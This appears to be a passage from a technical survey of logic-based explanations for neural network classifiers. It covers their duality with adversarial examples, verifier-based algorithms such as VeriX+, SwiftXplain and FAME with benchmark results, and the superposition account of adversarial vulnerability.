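An explanation such as "the height is 1.825 m" is also needlessly narrow if any nearby height would give the same prediction. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens each value in an abductive explanation as far as possible while still guaranteeing the prediction.

Their example is a program that computes a student's score as the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks alone guarantee it. Widening these two marks into ranges, in steps of 0.2, shows that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 together with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 would also guarantee a B.

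Contrastive explanations can also specify values. For this student, raising the project mark to 10 would earn an A. That value lies outside the abductive explanation's range for the project. Under the duality, the two explanations must have no permitted value in common for at least one feature. This is the 2019 idea of sets that break each other, with ranges instead of single values.

Izza and colleagues tested the abductive version on 38 datasets using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Producing a widened explanation took about 7 seconds on average, though the slowest dataset averaged 144 seconds.

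### Particular classes and small changes

The 2020 theorem covers explanations that answer "why not something else?", but people often ask why they did not get one particular result. Ignatiev and colleagues call an answer to this second question a targeted contrastive explanation. They can compute one with a similar procedure, but their theorem does not cover it.

The earlier classifier with the classes red, green and blue shows why. When a and b are both true, the prediction is red, and {a} is the only abductive explanation. To get blue, both features must become false, so the targeted explanation is {a, b}. Its minimal hitting sets are {a} and {b}, but b alone guarantees only "not blue", rather than red. The duality holds again if one explains "not blue" instead of "red", because there are then only two classes. *Why This and Not That* (2025) develops a separate logical framework for questions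 of the form "Why P, but not Q?"

The theorem also doesn't account for the size of a change. Turning one pixel from black to white changes one feature, while the fast gradient sign method can change all 784 pixels by an amount too small to see, so counting features makes the first change look far smaller. Most research on adversarial examples limits how far the values may move, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds such a limit to the definitions of both kinds of explanation.

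### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Even with a suitable distance, an input that changes the prediction is not always an adversarial example. The confusion is understandable, because researchers who want explanations and researchers who want attacks often solve the same problem. They look for an input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

where the first term keeps x′ close to the original input x, and the second pushes the model's output f(x′) towards a desired result y. The weight λ sets the balance. Sandra Wachter and colleagues accordingly described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

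Freiesleben disagrees, mainly because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He adds that a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be within a chosen distance. Attackers may prefer one that is further away, since other models are more likely to misclassify it too.

Closeness matters for explanations because a needless change can mislead. Suppose a woman is refused a loan that she would have got with a higher salary, but the alternative she is shown describes a man with a higher salary. She might conclude that her sex counted against her when it made no difference.

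Freiesleben also suggests why the same search tends to produce attacks on image classifiers but sensible advice about loans. Training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a nearby image with a different prediction is probably one the model handles badly. Tables of personal data have fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and models are often more reliable on such data.

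Contrastive explanations do not exactly match either of his categories. For the weekend visit to the cheap restaurant, the contrastive explanation {p, w} changes two features, although changing e alone would change the prediction, so it does not give the closest alternative. Contrastive explanations do avoid the problem in the loan example, because a minimal set cannot include a feature that makes no difference. The definition does not use the true label, so the changed prediction may be right or wrong.

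## Explanations computed with robustness tools, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, verifiers could check the robustness of networks with hundreds of units, while exact explanation methods could handle only a few tens. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva called the 2019 theorem "not readily applicable" to explanations of single predictions, because it describes a class as a whole. The 2020 duality does cover single predictions, but it considers every possible input, however different from the original, whereas a verifier searches only a small neighbourhood. Huang and Marques-Silva added a distance limit that restricts the duality to such a neighbourhood.

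### Explanations within a distance

Let v be the input, c its predicted class and ε the largest distance allowed. The inputs within ε of v form a ball. A set of features X guarantees the prediction within the ball if

xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε implies κ(x) = c, for every input x

and a set of features Y can change the prediction within the ball if

xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c, for some input x.

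A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, and a distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change it. The 2020 definitions are the special case where distance is the number of changed features and ε is large enough for the ball to contain every input.

For example, suppose a classifier with three real-number features predicts 1 if x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) gets a 1. With no distance limit, changing any one feature far enough changes the prediction, so the only abductive explanation contains all three. Now suppose the sizes of the changes to the features may add up to at most 1. Changing x₁ to 0 or 2 still changes the prediction. But if x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3, so the prediction remains 1. The set {1} is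 now the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

### Adversarial examples and the duality in a ball

The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation. Changing all of them can change the prediction, so one can remove features from the set until no smaller set would still do so. In the example above, (0.5, 1.5, 1) is in the ball and has prediction 0. It changes features 1 and 2, but changing feature 1 is enough, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Conversely, every contrastive explanation corresponds to at least one adversarial example in the ball. As in the 2019 paper, the new prediction need not be wrong.

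Huang and Marques-Silva are not quite right to add that, if an input differs from v on features that can change the prediction, some adversarial example is at least as close to v as that input. For example, (1.1, 1, 1) differs from v = (1, 1, 1) only on feature 1, which can change the prediction within a distance of 1, but no input within 0.1 of v gets a different prediction. The rest of their argument does not depend on this claim.

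The 2020 duality holds inside the ball too, because its direct proof works for any set of permitted inputs that includes the original.

However, explanations can change when the ball grows. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three features and the input (1, 1, 1). The classifier predicts 0 for four inputs and 1 for all others. Distance is again the sum of the changes.

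| Largest distance | Adversarial examples | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | {2} and {1, 3} |
| 1.5 | The same two, (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5) | {1} and {3} | {1, 3} |

At a distance of 1, fixing feature 2 is enough to guarantee the prediction, because both adversarial examples change that feature. At 1.5, there are two new adversarial examples that don't change feature 2, so fixing it is no longer enough. In general, a set of features that guarantees the prediction in a large ball also does so in a smaller one, but may not in a larger one. The example also refutes a remark in the 2023 paper that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the distance grows, since here it falls from two to one.

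If the ball contains no adversarial example, there are no contrastive explanations, and the only abductive explanation is the empty set. This fits the duality, because the empty set hits every set in an empty collection. But the empty set is an odd answer to "why is this a 5?" A distance-restricted explanation is a set of features that must stay fixed to rule out adversarial examples nearby, and no features need to stay fixed when the prediction is robust.

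### Using a verifier to find an explanation

The deletion algorithm, which frees features one at a time, can use a robustness verifier as its oracle. At each step, the verifier searches the ball for an adversarial example that leaves the fixed features unchanged. If there is one, the algorithm fixes the newly freed feature again.

In the example with distance 1, suppose the algorithm tests the features in numerical order:

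1. It frees feature 1. No adversarial example changes feature 1 alone, so the feature stays free.
2. It frees feature 2 as well. The verifier finds (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the algorithm fixes feature 2 again.
3. It frees feature 3. No adversarial example changes only features 1 and 3, so feature 3 stays free.

The result is {2}. Starting with feature 2 gives {1, 3} instead.

The verifier must be able to hold chosen features fixed, must report only genuine adversarial examples, and must find one whenever one exists. In practice, it may run out of time before determining whether one exists. The algorithm then fixes the feature it was testing, as it would if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The final set of fixed features still guarantees the prediction, but it may include unnecessary ones. An ordinary attack such as the fast gradient sign method cannot replace the verifier because it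 can miss adversarial examples.

This gives the connection between the two fields a practical use, which one reviewer of the 2019 paper had found missing. The deletion algorithm, though, relies only on a simpler fact than the hitting-set theorem, namely that a set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when no adversarial example leaves them all unchanged. The theorem is useful for listing many explanations of the same prediction, but the experiments below compute one at a time.

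### From five inputs to whole images

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks were over ten times larger than those that exact explanation methods could handle before. However, each network has only five inputs, so an explanation took five calls to the verifier, Marabou. An explanation for an image with 784 pixels needs 784 calls, one after another.

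Izza and colleagues tried to shorten this sequence by running many calls in parallel. Freeing every feature that passes a separate test can allow an adversarial example. At distance 1 in the example above, features 1 and 2 can each be freed alone, but not together. Their algorithm, SwiftXplain, orders the features and tests in parallel whether fixing only the first k is enough, for several values of k. If fixing the first 200 features is enough and fixing the first 199 is not, then feature 200 must stay fixed and all later features can be freed. Near the end, SwiftXplain tests the remaining features separately. If freeing each of them alone allows an adversarial example, it keeps them all fixed in one step.

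The networks had up to about 10,000 neurons for handwritten digits and 95,000 for traffic signs. On the largest network of each type, the deletion algorithm did not finish within four hours for any of the 25 images. SwiftXplain finished every time, in an average of 85 minutes for digits and 74 for traffic signs. On the four smaller networks, SwiftXplain was between 1.1 and 5 times as fast as the deletion algorithm, but it used more computing power in total because it had 60 processor cores and the deletion algorithm had two.

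The order in which an algorithm tests features affects both the size of the explanation and the time needed to compute it. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which first estimates how much a small change to each pixel could lower the network's score for its prediction. It then tries to free pixels in batches, starting with the least influential, and splits a batch in half if the verifier finds an adversarial example. On one traffic-sign network, the better order and a different way of splitting batches reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels with the earlier VeriX to 355. On one digit network, VeriX+ reduced the average time from 439 seconds to 42, but the explanations shrank only from 106 pixels to 101.

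These networks were far smaller than the largest in Izza and colleagues' tests. The simplest digit network had two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and classified 93.8% of images correctly.

### Approximate verifiers

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replaced the exact verifier with a faster one that only computes bounds. For each rival class i, let bᵢ be an upper bound on how far that class is ahead of the predicted class at the original input. It is negative if the predicted class is provably ahead. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that changing feature j could add to the rival's score relative to the predicted class, according to the same bounds. FAME can free a whole set of features A at once if

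bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, summing over all j in A, for every rival class i.

This is safe because the sum accounts for every freed feature changing in the worst possible way at once. FAME then recomputes the bounds and tries to free more features.

The bounds can be too loose, so FAME may keep a feature that an exact verifier would free. Its explanations still guarantee the prediction, but they are minimal only relative to its own approximate verifier.

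Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four of Wu and colleagues' networks. In a fully connected network, each unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. The table gives averages.

| Network | Features, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX+ | Features, FAME | Seconds, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
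| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations are not guaranteed to be minimal, but they can still be smaller than minimal ones. This is because a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest, as with {2} and {1, 3}, and the two methods free features in different orders.

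To make FAME's explanations minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on the remaining features. This cut the average explanation for the convolutional digit network from 122 features to 114. For the other three networks it removed less than one feature on average, but on the convolutional traffic-sign network it raised the total time from 7 seconds to 138, most of which was spent confirming that no more features could be removed.

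The sizes are hard to compare between papers. Wu and colleagues reported an average of about 180 pixels for VeriX+ on the fully connected digit network, while Boumazouza and colleagues measured 280 for the same network and distance. That gap is larger than any difference between the two methods in the table.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network, a deeper design in which some connections skip layers. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. Depending on its settings, it left an average of 476 or 241 of the 1,024 pixels out of the explanation, so the explanations contained about half or three quarters of the image.

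*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, September 2026) uses a general-purpose logical solver instead of a robustness verifier, and simplifies the solver's task by fixing whether some of the network's internal units are active. Kolárik and colleagues argue that methods based on robustness verifiers depend too heavily on the number of features and the order in which they are tested. They also point out that the resulting explanations treat each feature separately, so they cannot express a relationship such as "this pixel is brighter than that one".

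To decide which units to leave unfixed, Kolárik and colleagues find an adversarial example and pick the units that switch on or off between it and the original input. They report that their method can explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not. But they acknowledge that the formulas "remain large and complex" and that people need further tools to interpret them.

### Do robust networks have simpler explanations?

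Because verifiers can compute explanations, researchers can test whether making a network more robust also makes its explanations smaller. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained version of the fully connected digit network with an adversarially trained one. For correctly classified, unaltered images, explanations averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the adversarially trained one, or 28% fewer.

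These averages leave out images with no adversarial example in the ball, whose explanations are empty. This excluded 4% of the 300 images for the ordinary network and 52% of the 300 for the adversarially trained one. If the empty explanations are counted as zero pixels, the averages become about 170 for the ordinary network and 61 for the adversarially trained one, which is 64% lower.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained network has smaller explanations because it has learned which pixels matter and needs fewer of them. That may be true, but the definition gives a simpler reason. If training removes some adversarial examples from the ball and adds none, every set of features that guaranteed the prediction before still does, so the smallest abductive explanation cannot grow. Smaller explanations are therefore largely another measure of robustness, and are little evidence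 that people would find the network easier to understand. The result also comes from one pair of very small networks trained on one set of images.

An explanation of 128 pixels may not help a person much. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves list size as a problem, because people struggle to reason about many things at once. A picture may be easier to take in than a list. For a 30 mph sign, VeriX+ highlighted 117 pixels, mostly around the number, while the earlier VeriX highlighted 276, many of them in the background. Wu and colleagues consider the smaller explanation more sensible. But both sets guarantee the same prediction by the same network, and a person might conclude that the network relies on the number or on the background, depending on which picture they saw. Wu and colleagues leave the question of how useful the explanations are to people for future work.

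The explanations can help detect a network's mistakes without anyone looking at the pixels. They tended to be larger when the network was wrong, averaging 399 pixels for the ordinary digit network's mistakes. A simple classifier that used the explanation's size and the network's confidence told right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on test sets drawn from equal numbers of each.

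### Superposition as a possible cause

The duality holds for every classifier, even a list of four rules, so it cannot explain why neural networks in particular are so easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a cause. Superposition lets a network represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions must overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others.

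This interference is usually small because few concepts are active at once. An attacker, however, can activate many of them together. If the attacker raises concept i by δᵢ, and its direction overlaps with that of a target concept by oᵢ, the target's activation changes by

δ₁o₁ + δ₂o₂ + … + δₘoₘ

which can be large even if every term is tiny.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that compress 100 concepts into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making each concept rarer in the data increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped when pairs of concepts shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness each affected the other in these networks.

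The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can yet control superposition in them directly, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. On these they trained sparse autoencoders, which are designed to break a layer's activity into separate concepts. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many concepts in the last stage as ordinary images did. Both findings fit their account, but they acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may have other causes.

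If superposition is the main cause, they argue, the goals of interpretability and robustness research are closely aligned, because reducing superposition would make networks both harder to fool and easier to interpret. However, a network with less superposition can represent fewer concepts. This connection differs from the duality because it concerns concepts inside the network rather than input features, and it could turn out to be false without affecting the theorem.
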